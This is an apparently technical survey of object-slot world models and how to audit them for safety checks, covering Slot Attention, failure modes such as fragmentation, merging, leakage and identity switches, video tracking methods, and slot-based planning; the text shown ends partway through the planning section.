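# Object slots as units for auditing learned world models

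## World models, object slots and what an audit needs

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, usually given the actions an agent such as a robot or driverless car might take. Engineers use world models mostly for planning. The agent tries out many sequences of actions inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. If a model forecasts where a car and the people around it will be over the next few seconds, someone can in principle also check the forecast against a safety rule, such as "stay two metres from every person", before the car moves. The check has to find the people in the model's internal state, but in most world models nobody can tell which parts of that state represent them. Object slots are one proposed solution. A model with slots divides a scene into a small set of vectors, called slots, each meant to stand for one object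 or for the background. Auditing such a model means finding out whether its slots do stand for objects, and how much weaker a safety guarantee becomes where they do not.

### What a world model contains

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define a world model as three functions applied in turn. An encoder turns an observation xₜ, typically a camera image, into a latent state zₜ, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. A dynamics function advances the latent state by one time step. A decoder turns the new latent state back into a predicted observation:

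xₜ₊₁ = dec(dyn(enc(xₜ)))

Models for control also feed the agent's action into the dynamics. Running the dynamics repeatedly on their own output gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. The decoder is optional. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting the latent state of the next observation and never reconstruct the image, so an auditor has no picture of what the model predicts.

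Usually, no single number in the latent state represents the pedestrian's position or the car's speed. Peper and colleagues attribute this to distributed representations: a neural network tends to spread each feature of the world over several latent variables, and each variable carries parts of several features.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a theorem about an idealised world whose true variables are independent and Gaussian. The LeJEPA training method pushes the encoder to give similar latent states to consecutive observations while keeping the overall distribution of latent states Gaussian. In this world, the best possible encoder returns the true variables rotated or reflected (multiplied by an orthogonal matrix). Training cannot determine which rotation or reflection, because the Gaussian distribution has the same spread in every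 direction.

Suppose a street has one car at position c and one pedestrian at position p, both in standardised units. One optimal encoder returns c and p. Another returns 0.6c + 0.8p and 0.8c − 0.6p, and reaches exactly the same training loss. Each of the second encoder's numbers mixes the two positions, but no information is lost, since 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second gives back p. Someone with labelled examples can fit that formula, which is why Klindt and colleagues present the result as good news.

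They also prove that planning in the rotated state yields the same actions at the same cost, provided that rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged. Good planning is therefore not evidence that the coordinates mean anything. The condition on the cost also matters for safety, because a cost that no rotation changes can depend only on the length of the state vector, so it cannot include a rule about the gap between a particular car and a particular pedestrian.

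In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that has to slide a cup to the left while a nearby knife stays put. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. They prove that a further rotation separates the variables again if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and a technical condition rules out exact cancellations. The first condition is mild in many settings, but it looks harder to meet in raw video of a street, where a car and a pedestrian can each appear anywhere in view and so can each affect every pixel.

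### A guarantee and its weakest link

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit account of what a safety check on a world model should deliver. Its framework has three parts. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, which may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model must also cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. The paper proposes this framework because testing alone can miss serious failures, however long it continues.

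A guarantee relative to the world model depends on how accurate that model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of this dependence. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confident that a policy proven to meet its specification for n steps in the model will also meet it in the real world. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps, that is about 90%.

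Besides predicting the future accurately, a world model needs a counterpart for each term in the specification, such as "person" or "distance". This is usually a readout, a function that turns latent variables into a quantity people understand. Peper and colleagues require that a readout v satisfy v(dyn(z)) = dynₚₕᵧₛ(v(z)), where dyn is the model's dynamics and dynₚₕᵧₛ is the real physics. Running the model and then reading off the positions must give the same answer as reading off the positions and letting the world run. If the readout misidentifies a pedestrian as a lamppost, the verifier's proof remains valid but doesn't protect the pedestrian. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose verified programs can still act unsafely when the observed state is wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange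 (2026) describes a "contract" between the learned model and the true environment that must hold for any verification to be reliable. In his example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that the model predicts is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measures how much less often a planner keeps to a rule when it has to estimate an object's position from a world model's latent state. A simulated robot arm pushed a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, with the centre cell off limits unless a coloured sign permitted entry. The world model had no explicit objects, so a trained readout estimated the cube's position from each predicted latent state, and the planner rejected any push that seemed to end in the forbidden cell. The cube stayed within the rules in 64.7% of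 400 runs, compared with 93% when the planner used the simulator's true positions. The estimates were off by only 3.1 cm on average, in cells 13.3 cm wide, but by 19 cm or more for about one push in a hundred. Enlarging the cube's assumed footprint as a safety margin raised compliance to 88.7%.

The wording of the rule mattered about as much as the perception. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs against one rule, that the cube must keep out of the centre cell. The robot obeyed in 94.8% of runs if "the cube" means its centre point, but in 65.5% if it means the whole cube. Object slots would not close this gap, because a person has to decide what the rule means.

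This link is likely to matter more as proofs become easier to produce. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this area, Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models improved so fast that the agency dropped its plan to develop specialised ones and focused on a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (revised May 2026), Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. One such assumption is that a particular vector represents a particular pedestrian.

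### The case for objects

People write safety rules about objects. Rule 163 in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a section of Britain's Highway Code, advises drivers to leave at least two metres when passing a pedestrian walking in the road, and at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at speeds up to 30 mph. The rule depends on what kind of object is present and where it is, and it applies to any number of objects.

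The latent state of an object-centric world model has a matching shape. It is a set of slots, and the model's dynamics predict each one. Many such models get their slots from Slot Attention, an algorithm where slots compete over several rounds for the features of an image. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which all slots share one format and any slot can take any object. The paper compares slots to "object files", psychology's term for the temporary record that the mind keeps of each thing it follows.

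Slots are attractive for writing rules because they share a format. One readout for class and one for position work on every slot, so an engineer can require that, at every predicted step, the position of every slot the class readout labels a person is at least two metres from the car's. The same rule covers any number of pedestrians up to the slot budget, the number of slots the model may use. There is some evidence that a model can handle more slots and objects than it was trained with. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on computer-rendered scenes of at most six simple solids, then gave it eleven slots and scenes of up to ten, and it still separated the objects well. With a single undivided vector, an engineer has to train a readout for "the nearest person", or for some fixed number of people, and train another when the rule changes.

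Slots should also make predictions easier to inspect. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a single undifferentiated vector may predict well but is difficult to inspect or intervene on. Object-level predictions, by contrast, show the predicted motion of each object under a proposed plan, as Donninelli and Panizon (2026) argue for their slot-based model in *GOLeWM*. When a check fails, an auditor can identify the slot and the time step, and look at the slot's mask, the region of the image it drew from. Slots may also help formal verification, since Dalrymple and colleagues report that verification tools work better with modular, interpretable abstractions. One level on their scale of specifications has this structure, with logic at the top and neural components underneath that bind human concepts to physical states.

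### The case against taking slots at their word

Training does not require a slot to match what a person would call an object. Slot models learn by rebuilding images or by predicting future latent states, and any division of the scene that does this well gives a low loss. Locatello and colleagues write that the specialisation of slots is "implicit and fully driven by the downstream task", and they tested it only on artificial images. On a dataset of Tetris-like shapes, one training run in five cut the picture into stripes, which was easy to catch because that run rebuilt its images badly. The fault would be much harder to notice in a model that rebuilds images well but splits people between slots.

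The survey *World Models* (2026) calls object-centric states more interpretable and notes that they assume an environment that separates cleanly into discrete entities. Streets only partly do, since a pedestrian may be pushing a pram or wheeling a bicycle. For the two-metre rule, the pram or bicycle should probably count as part of the person, but a model that learns from pixels has no access to the rule's purpose.

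Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can define safety for a whole driverless car even where they cannot define correctness for its object detector. For example, engineers can require that the car hit nobody. But the verifier has to check that requirement on predicted states, so someone must still say which part of the state represents a person.

### One street, five terms

In this example, a roadside camera faces a lane with no pavement. A pedestrian is walking along the far edge, and a car approaching from behind them will soon pass between them and the camera. The world model has four slots and receives the camera images and the car's planned speed and steering. The specification requires the car to stay at least two metres from every person.

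**Binding** is the correspondence between a slot and an object in the scene. If binding succeeds, slot 1 holds the car, slot 2 the pedestrian and slot 3 the road and houses, while slot 4 stays empty. The check then compares the positions read from slots 1 and 2 at each step of the rollout. Binding can fail in four ways.

**Fragmentation** happens when one object is spread over several slots. Slot 2 might hold a pedestrian's head and chest, and slot 4 the legs. If the class readout labels both pieces a person, the check treats one pedestrian as two people, which does little harm, but if it recognises neither piece, the check leaves the pedestrian unprotected. Something like fragmentation occurred in one of Donninelli and Panizon's training runs on PushT, a task in which a small pusher shoves a T-shaped block. One slot followed the block, a second slot's mask covered part of it, and the block's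 position was readable from both, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.963.

**Merging** means that several objects, or an object and the background, share one slot. When the car draws level with the pedestrian, one slot may represent both. A single vector then encodes the two objects, and a readout that returns one position per slot cannot give the gap between them, which the rule is about. A pedestrian in dark clothes may also merge with the houses behind, and the check would then miss the pedestrian.

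**Leakage** occurs when the slot bound to one object also holds information about another. It can occur even when the masks look perfect. For example, slot 2 may cover exactly the pedestrian's pixels while its vector also encodes the car's position. If the position readout learned from footage in which pedestrians always step aside for cars, it may infer the pedestrian's position partly from the car's, and would then be wrong about a pedestrian who does not step aside. In the same PushT run, position readouts from the pusher's slot had a correlation of 0.999 for the pusher and 0.873 for the block. Part of the block's correlation may come from the task itself, since the pusher spends much of its time near the block and its position therefore roughly indicates the block's.

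An **identity switch** occurs when an object moves from one slot to another during a video. For example, the car hides the pedestrian for half a second, and afterwards slot 1 holds the pedestrian and slot 2 the car. Each frame still looks right on its own, but a rule that refers back in time, such as "wait until the pedestrian who stepped out has left the road", is then applied to the wrong object. Slot Attention alone doesn't guarantee a fixed order of objects, so the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) initializes each step's slots from the previous step's. Donninelli and Panizon encode each image separately, train the slots to keep the same roles, and leave hidden objects to future work.

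### The order of an audit

The steps below build on one another, and a bad enough result at any of them can end the audit early.

1. Establish how the model forms its slots and carries them from frame to frame. This fixes the slot budget and suggests which binding errors to expect.
2. Examine how the dynamics predict each slot, and what the model's planning results do and do not reveal about its slots.
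3. Write the specification over slots and readouts, and decide what its words mean, down to whether a distance runs from a person's centre or from an outstretched arm.
4. Score the slots against labelled objects, on footage like that of the place where the system will run, and count the fragments, mergers and switches.
5. Test what information each slot's vector holds, because leakage leaves no trace in the masks.
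6. Carry the measured error rates into the guarantee and work out how much of it survives.
7. Compare the result with other sources of object-level units, such as a detector that learned from human labels.

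## How Slot Attention divides a scene and follows objects through video

Most slot-based models form their slots with Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, or a close variant. The algorithm sorts the features of a single image into slots. Video models need a further mechanism to keep each object in the same slot between frames. A slot's contents depend on the features, the slots' starting values and what the model has to predict in training. An auditor who knows these choices can make a fair guess at where a model will split, merge or lose track of people.

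### One round of Slot Attention

An encoder network first turns the image into N feature vectors, one for each small patch, and adds information about each patch's position. The algorithm starts with K slots, where K is the slot budget. In the original version, these are random draws from one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns during training. Each round has five steps.

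1. One learned linear map turns each patch's features into a key, which serves for matching, and another turns them into a value, the content that a slot can absorb. A third map turns each slot into a query.
2. The algorithm scores every patch n against every slot k with the dot product of key and query, divided by the square root of their length D: mₙₖ = keyₙ · queryₖ / √D. The score is high when the patch resembles what the slot already holds.
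3. A softmax turns each patch's K scores into positive shares that add up to one: aₙₖ = exp(mₙₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mₙⱼ), where j runs over the slots.
4. Each slot receives the average of all patch values, weighted by its shares: uₖ = Σₙ aₙₖ valueₙ / Σₙ aₙₖ.
5. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines uₖ with the slot's previous vector. A second small network can then adjust the result.

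Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training, with the same learned weights for every slot and every round.

Step 3 makes the slots compete. Because a patch's shares add up to one, a slot can increase its share only if other slots' shares shrink, and every patch is fully divided among the slots. An ordinary Transformer applies the softmax over the inputs instead. Each slot would then distribute its weight over the patches regardless of the other slots, and several slots could settle on the same object. Performance dropped significantly when Locatello and colleagues made that change. The averaging in step 4 prevents a large car from producing a bigger update than a small pedestrian. Using a plain weighted sum instead made training less stable and scores much lower.

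### A two-slot example

A simplified example omits the learned layers, so the keys, queries and values are the vectors themselves and each slot becomes the average from step 4. Two of the four patches show a car and have features (1, 0), and the other two show a pedestrian and have features (0, 1). The slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and multiplying the dot products by 10 replaces the learned scaling.

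A car patch scores 6 with slot 1 and 4 with slot 2. The softmax gives slot 1 a share of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), about 0.88, and slot 2 a share of 0.12. For a pedestrian patch, the shares are reversed. Slot 1 therefore moves to the weighted average (0.88, 0.12), and slot 2 to (0.12, 0.88). In the second round, a car patch scores 8.8 with slot 1 and 1.2 with slot 2, and over 99.9% of each patch's weight goes to one slot, up from about 88% in the first round.

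Other starting values show how easily the same arithmetic goes wrong.

| Starting slots | Result |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | The slots separate slowly: the larger share of each patch is 55% in the first round, 73% in the second and 99% in the third |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | Every patch splits evenly in every round, and the slots never separate |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), both closer to the car | Competition pushes slot 2 to the pedestrian; with a softmax over patches, both slots would end up on the car |
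| A third slot at (0.62, 0.38) beside the original two | Slot 1 and the third slot both move to (1, 0) and split each car patch about equally |
| One slot only | The slot gets every patch in full and settles at (0.5, 0.5), an average of car and pedestrian |

The last two rows show small examples of fragmentation and merging. Fragmentation can occur because nothing built into Slot Attention keeps a spare slot from binding to part of an object that another slot already represents. Merging occurs when a scene has more objects than slots, so some objects must share a slot.

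The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. Soft k-means lets a point belong to several centres in different proportions. The example above is soft k-means with a dot product in place of a distance. Locatello and colleagues tried the same simplification in a full model, keeping the encoder and decoder. On simple rendered scenes, a score for how well slots group the pixels of labelled objects (100% is perfect) fell from 98.8% to 75.5%, so clustering alone still works fairly well on such scenes. But a clustering method groups whatever its features make similar, whether that is an object, a colour or a region of the image.

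An audit has to hold the number of rounds fixed. Running more rounds than in training usually sharpens the division, especially in crowded scenes, but it can make positions less accurate, so it could be the worse choice for a rule about distances. In one ten-object scene from Locatello and colleagues, the error in a large sphere's predicted position grew from 0.47 after one round to 0.73 after five, on coordinates that run from −3 to 3.

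### Interchangeable slots

Slots are exchangeable. If π is any reordering of the slots, then

SlotAttention(inputs, π · slots) = π · SlotAttention(inputs, slots).

Swapping the starting values of slots 1 and 2 swaps their final contents and changes nothing else, because the same weights process every slot. One readout can therefore serve all the slots, but a slot's number carries no information. Slot 2 may hold the pedestrian on one run and the car on the next, because the starting values are drawn at random. A specification must therefore identify slots by their contents, as in "every slot that the class readout labels a person", rather than by number.

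The order of the patches makes no difference either, so a slot can get its object's location only from the position information that the encoder attached to each patch. When Locatello and colleagues removed that information, predicted positions became clearly worse.

The table suggests a drawback of random starts. Jia, Liu and Huang (2022) argue in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization* that slots with similar starting values compete ambiguously for the same objects. Their method learns a separate starting vector for each slot. Locatello and colleagues had tried a similar approach, with a separate distribution for each slot, and found that it made unsupervised object discovery worse. Jia and colleagues made separate starting vectors work by changing how the training signal reaches them. Their model runs the usual rounds without tracking gradients, then runs one more round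 and passes its gradient straight back to the starting vectors.

Giving each slot its own learned start removes some of the flexibility that made slots attractive for writing rules. If all slots start from one shared distribution, an engineer can draw extra slots for a busy street, but adding a slot with its own start means retraining the model. Slots with separate starts may also specialise, and Jia and colleagues see an advantage in a slot coming to represent a particular concept. If slots do specialise, an auditor should test the readouts on each slot separately, because a position readout that is accurate on a slot that usually holds cars may be poor on one that usually holds people.

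Spare slots, which hold no object, are rarely empty. Locatello and colleagues found that their models typically spread a plain background over all the slots, and in one set of five training runs only one model gave the background its own slot. A class readout therefore needs a "no object" answer, and someone has to check how often it gives that answer for a slot that holds a person.

### The decoder and the training target

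Slot Attention gets its training signal from whatever the model does with the slots afterwards. For unsupervised training, Locatello and colleagues used a decoder that rebuilds the image. It copies one slot's vector to every cell of a grid, adds position information, and runs a convolutional network that outputs a colour picture and a mask. It does this for each slot separately, with the same weights. A softmax over the slots makes the masks add up to one at every pixel, and the rebuilt image is the sum of the pictures weighted by their masks:

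ŷ = Σₖ maskₖ × pictureₖ, with loss ‖ŷ − x‖².

Here x is the original image. A plausible reason this tends to produce objects is that each slot is a short vector, and a whole red cube takes fewer numbers to describe than half a cube and half a sphere. This explanation applies only when objects are the units that take the fewest numbers to describe, which is often not the case in a photograph of a street.

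Such a model has two masks for each slot, and an auditor needs to know which one they are viewing. The attention mask consists of the shares aₙₖ and shows where the slot drew its content from. The decoder's mask shows which part of the image the slot rebuilds. The two masks may not match, and the one scored varies from paper to paper.

A model trained on labelled data doesn't need the decoder. Locatello and colleagues trained a small classifier, shared by all slots, to output the shape, colour, material, size and position of one object per slot. The labels have no natural order, so training used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of slots and labelled objects with the lowest total error. The attention masks came to follow object outlines even though the training data included no labelled masks. This version is useful for an audit because the readouts come with the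 model, but it requires labelled footage, which slots were supposed to make unnecessary.

### From pixels to pretrained features

Rebuilding pixels works on scenes of plainly coloured solids and fails on photographs. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, suggest that a model can reduce its pixel error quickly by matching colours, and so never has to find anything else. Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes the target. A network called DINO, which learned from a large photo collection without labels, turns each image patch into a feature vector. The slots then have to rebuild these vectors in place of the pixels:

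loss = ‖Decoder(slots) − h‖², where h contains the DINO features of all patches.

Features of this kind vary little within an object. A pedestrian's coat and trousers may differ greatly in colour but have similar features, so one slot can describe both without using much of its capacity.

Two experiments by Seitzer and colleagues show that the target made the difference. When they gave the model DINO's features as input but still made it rebuild pixels, the masks turned into stripes. When they trained an ordinary encoder from scratch and made the slots rebuild DINO features, the model did about as well as with the pretrained encoder. Targets from three other self-supervised networks also worked. According to *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025), rebuilding such features has gradually become a new paradigm in the field.

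The choice of decoder still affects what the model groups as one object. Seitzer and colleagues compared a simple decoder, which processes each slot separately, with a Transformer decoder, which rebuilds the patches one after another using all the slots. The Transformer had roughly half the reconstruction error and drew tighter masks. On photographs, however, it tended to put objects of the same category into one slot, so it could merge two pedestrians on a street. The simple decoder was better at separating individuals. High reconstruction error was a sign of the striped masks on Tetris-like shapes, but here the model with the lower error was worse at separating individuals, so an auditor can't use reconstruction error to choose between models.

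Pretrained features also bring in assumptions from outside the model. Slots can separate only what the features separate, and the features were learned from a photo collection that may contain few scenes like the one under audit. The features are also coarse. In the experiments on photographs, the masks had 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, and a distant pedestrian can be smaller than one cell. Seitzer and colleagues found that whether objects stayed whole or broke into parts still depended on the number of slots, and that a fixed number was often wrong for a given image.

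The decoder can also be a pretrained image generator. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (Akan, 2025) adapts a diffusion model in this way and adds a separate vector, the register token, for background and style. The slots then need to carry less information about the scene as a whole. Akan designed the method for editing images and video rather than for finding accurate positions.

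### Passing slots from frame to frame

Running Slot Attention separately on each video frame finds objects but doesn't follow them, because each frame starts from new random slots. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2021) introduced SAVi, a model that connects the frames by alternating between a corrector and a predictor. The corrector is Slot Attention, which updates the slots from the current frame. The predictor is a small Transformer in which the slots exchange information, and its output becomes the starting slots for the next frame.

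The two-slot example shows why this works. After two rounds, slot 1 is almost exactly (1, 0). If it starts the next frame with that value, it gets the car's patches immediately, whereas a fresh start could assign them to slot 2 by chance. The method assumes that an object resembles its own recent past more than it resembles anything else in view. Two similar people who cross paths, or a pedestrian who disappears behind a van, break that assumption. Kipf and colleagues show a heavily occluded scene in which SAVi loses objects and swaps their identities. The exchange of information between slots in the predictor helps model collisions, but it can also cause leakage, since each slot can take in information about the others.

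SAVi also changed the training target. On rendered scenes with realistic textures, a version trained to rebuild pixels without hints divided the image into fixed rectangles or stripes. Kipf and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames. Pixels that move together are easier to describe together, so the slots formed around moving objects. Flow estimated by another network worked almost as well as the simulator's true flow. However, flow doesn't help separate stationary objects from a stationary background. With a fixed camera, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and the kerb itself both have zero flow.

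The other addition was a hint in the first frame, such as a box around each object or a point at its centre. The hint sets a slot's starting value, and the model kept working when the points were off by up to about 20% of an object's size. Hints also let a person decide what counts as one object. When Kipf and colleagues gave a trained model one box around a pair of toy fists, a single slot followed both, but when they gave it two boxes, a separate slot followed each fist. An engineer could likewise draw one box around a pedestrian and the pram they are pushing to mark them as one object, a choice that training leaves open. But hints are given only in the first frame, and most pedestrians in a day of footage walk into view later.

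*Causal-JEPA* (2026) describes SAVi as a standard object-centric encoder in earlier world-model research. One set of its experiments used a version of SAVi with seven slots and two rounds of attention, trained on six-frame clips of 64 × 64 pixels. In *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that the first frame is harder than later ones because its starting slots contain no information about the video. They added a small module that predicts better starting slots from the first frame's features, then ran three rounds of attention on that frame and one on each later frame.

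### Predicting where patches will go

A model that reconstructs each frame can do so without using motion, since everything it needs is already in the frame. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) introduces VideoSAUR, which must instead predict, for each patch in the current frame, which patches will have similar features k frames later.

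The target comes from pretrained features. Let Aᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity (the similarity in direction, from −1 to 1) between patch i now and patch j in the later frame. A softmax over the non-negative similarities turns each row into probabilities:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Aᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(Aᵢₗ/τ), with Pᵢⱼ = 0 where Aᵢⱼ is negative.

The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the decoder's predictions. Lowering the temperature τ gives the best match a larger share of the probability. Suppose a patch of a pedestrian's coat has only two candidate matches, with similarity 0.9 to the place where the coat will be and 0.6 to another person's coat. At τ = 0.1, the right place gets 95% of the probability, so the decoder mostly has to predict motion. At τ = 1, it gets 57%, so the decoder mostly has to predict which things look alike. Zadaianchuk and colleagues got the best results with temperatures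 between these two.

Slots have limited capacity, so the efficient way to make these predictions is to put patches that move together in the same slot. Psychologists call this grouping principle common fate. Unlike optical flow, the target still provides a signal when nothing moves, because features also separate a person from a wall. It was also more robust than optical flow when the camera moved. It depends on good pretrained features and a value of k that suits the speed of the scene. It does little to separate two similar people walking side by side, because one shared slot would predict both sets of patches well.

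VideoSAUR also has a decoder, SlotMixer, that uses less compute because it mixes the slots first and then decodes each patch once, rather than once per slot. This design does less to make slots correspond to objects. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, some training runs found no objects, and Zadaianchuk and colleagues report that these failures disappeared with the similarity loss. On real video they still kept feature reconstruction as a second loss, because the combination worked better.

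### Making each slot resemble itself

None of these training targets directly penalises an identity switch. If the car and the pedestrian trade slots, the model can rebuild the frame just as well as before. SlotContrast, from Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, adds a loss that does. It compares slot i in the previous frame with slot i in the current one, and with all the other slots:

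ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ(t−1), sᵢ(t))/τ) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(sim(sᵢ(t−1), sⱼ(t))/τ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, τ is again a temperature, and j runs over every other slot in the same video and in all the other videos of the training batch. The full training loss adds the average of ℓᵢ, with a weight α, to the reconstruction of pretrained features. (Most contrastive losses also include the matching pair in the bottom sum. Manasyan and colleagues' formula leaves it out, so the loss can fall below zero.)

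Suppose there are two slots, τ = 0.1, and one slot has similarity 0.9 to its own successor and 0.1 to the other slot. Then ℓᵢ is −8. If the two objects trade places, the similarities swap too, and ℓᵢ rises to +8.

If the loss compared slots only within a single video, a model could satisfy it by learning starting slots that are very different from each other and hardly updating them. Including other videos prevents this. All videos share the same starting slots, so slot 1 would look similar in every video, and the loss penalizes that similarity. To keep the loss low, the model has to make its slots reflect what is in each video.

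SlotContrast produces slots that tend to keep the same object, which a rule about "the pedestrian who stepped out" needs. But the loss contains no information about true identity. It treats slot i's object in the previous frame as correct and penalizes change. A slot that slides from a pedestrian to the wall behind over many frames incurs only a small penalty at each step. The loss may also make distance harder to measure. It is lowest when a slot's vector barely changes, but a moving pedestrian's position has to change, and only the reconstruction loss pushes the vector to reflect that. Testing a position readout on fast-moving objects would show whether this matters in a given model.

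### Matching slots instead of predicting them

SAVi, VideoSAUR's successor SlotContrast and many similar models use a learned predictor to carry slots from one frame to the next, on the assumption that following objects requires some information about how they move. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* by removing the predictor from SlotContrast and copying each slot unchanged into the next frame. On YouTube videos, the grouping score was 33.0 with copying and 32.1 with the predictor, a difference within the variation between runs. The predictor had been keeping the slots in order, which copying does without any learning.

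Frames still need to be linked in some way. When Li and colleagues processed each frame independently, they divided single frames as well as SlotContrast does, but their score over whole videos dropped to 12.1 because objects kept changing slots. Their method, Grounded Correspondence, lets objects change slots and undoes the changes afterwards.

The method chooses its starting slots from the image. A patch scores higher if its pretrained features resemble those of its neighbours, and lower if they resemble the average of the whole image, which is mostly background. The highest-scoring patch becomes the first starting slot. The method then lowers the score of every patch with similar features and picks again until it has K slots. One round of Slot Attention is then enough. Lowering the scores of similar patches prevents two slots from starting on one object, but it could also prevent a slot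 from starting on a second pedestrian whose features closely match the first one's.

Next, the method compares old and new slots. The cost of pairing old slot i with new slot j is one minus their cosine similarity, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the reordering π with the lowest total:

π* = argmin over π of Σᵢ [1 − cos(sᵢ(t−1), s_π(i)(t))].

Suppose the old slots are (1, 0) for the car and (0, 1) for the pedestrian, and the new frame yields (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The total cosine distance between old and new slots is about 1.78 if the order is kept and about 0.01 if the new slots are swapped, so the algorithm swaps them and each object gets its old slot number back. This step has no learned parameters, which helps an audit because anyone can recompute a match and see how close the alternatives were. The method did better than SlotContrast on two synthetic datasets and slightly worse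 on YouTube videos.

The matching assumes that the same objects are in view in both frames. Li and colleagues state that it can't recover an object's identity after an occlusion. This is because the formula compares only neighbouring frames and must pair every old slot with a new one. When the car hides the pedestrian, the pedestrian's number passes to whichever new slot is left over, perhaps one covering a piece of wall. When the pedestrian reappears, the algorithm has no earlier record to match them with.

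Li and colleagues conclude that following objects is a matching problem and that learned prediction is largely redundant. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Predicting Video Slot Attention Queries from Random Slot-Feature Pairs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), only partly supports this. It also found that copying slots beat the existing predictors. But the team then built a predictor that takes the next frame's features as input along with the current slots, and trained it on slots and features from randomly chosen moments within a short window. This predictor beat SlotContrast by about ten points on YouTube videos. Removing the random sampling hurt performance more than removing the next frame's features, which suggests that the older predictors had learned little about motion because their training didn't require it.

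Zhao and colleagues note that people who film videos tend to keep their subject in the frame, so slots change little from one moment to the next and copying them is a good guess. Copying may work less well for a fixed roadside camera, which doesn't follow its subjects, because a car can cross its view in a second or two.

Matching and the newer predictor both need the next frame, which a camera supplies while the car is driving. A rollout has no next frame, so a world model still needs a predictor that works from the slots alone. Plain copying can match SlotContrast's tracking score, so a good tracking score is not evidence that the model has learned how people and cars move.

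## World models that predict each slot, and what their planning results show

In a rollout, a slot model predicts every later state from the current slots and a list of planned actions. Researchers mostly judge such models by planning success, the share of trials in which an agent that plans inside the model reaches its goal. Planning results for a slot model are usually much easier to find than direct measurements of its binding, so an auditor needs to know how much those results reveal about binding.

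### One step of slot dynamics

Most recent designs predict slots with a transformer, in which vectors exchange information through attention. Some, such as the one in *Causal-JEPA*, let every slot attend to all slots at all time steps at once. The GOLeWM model of Donninelli and Panizon instead alternates between attention across slots and attention along time. One predicted step works like this:

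1. A small network turns the planned action into a vector, the action token, which joins the slots as an extra member of the set.
2. In relational attention, the slots and the action token of one time step attend to one another. A block's slot can take in the position of the pusher about to hit it.
3. In temporal attention, each slot attends only to its own past. This is where the model can get an object's speed, which a single frame doesn't reveal.
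4. After four layers of both, a linear map outputs a change for each slot, and the model adds it to the current slot: ŝₖ(t+1) = sₖ(t) + Δsₖ.
5. The predicted slots join the history, and the model repeats the procedure with the next action.

The predictor receives no slot numbers, so reordering the slots only reorders the predictions.

This exchange between slots can cause leakage, as it can in SAVi's predictor, so a test for leakage has to cover predicted slots as well as those that come straight from an image.

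Temporal attention helps only if the model has earlier frames to attend to. Donninelli and Panizon's planner starts each rollout from a single frame. That suits PushT, where the block moves only when the pusher shoves it, but one frame of a street doesn't show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still.

Models that predict each slot differ in how they receive the action. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach a copy of the action to every slot. They found that generating all the next slots from one action vector worked poorly because the whole scene had to pass through that vector.

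### How a planner uses the predictions

Most of the experiments below plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 random action sequences and uses the model to predict the outcome of each. It keeps the 30 sequences with the best predicted outcomes, draws 300 new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The agent carries out the resulting plan, typically 25 simulator steps, and then plans again.

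The goal is usually a picture. The encoder turns the picture into slots, and the planner scores a rollout by the distance between its final slots and the goal's:

J = Σₖ ‖ŝₖ(final) − sₖ(goal)‖²

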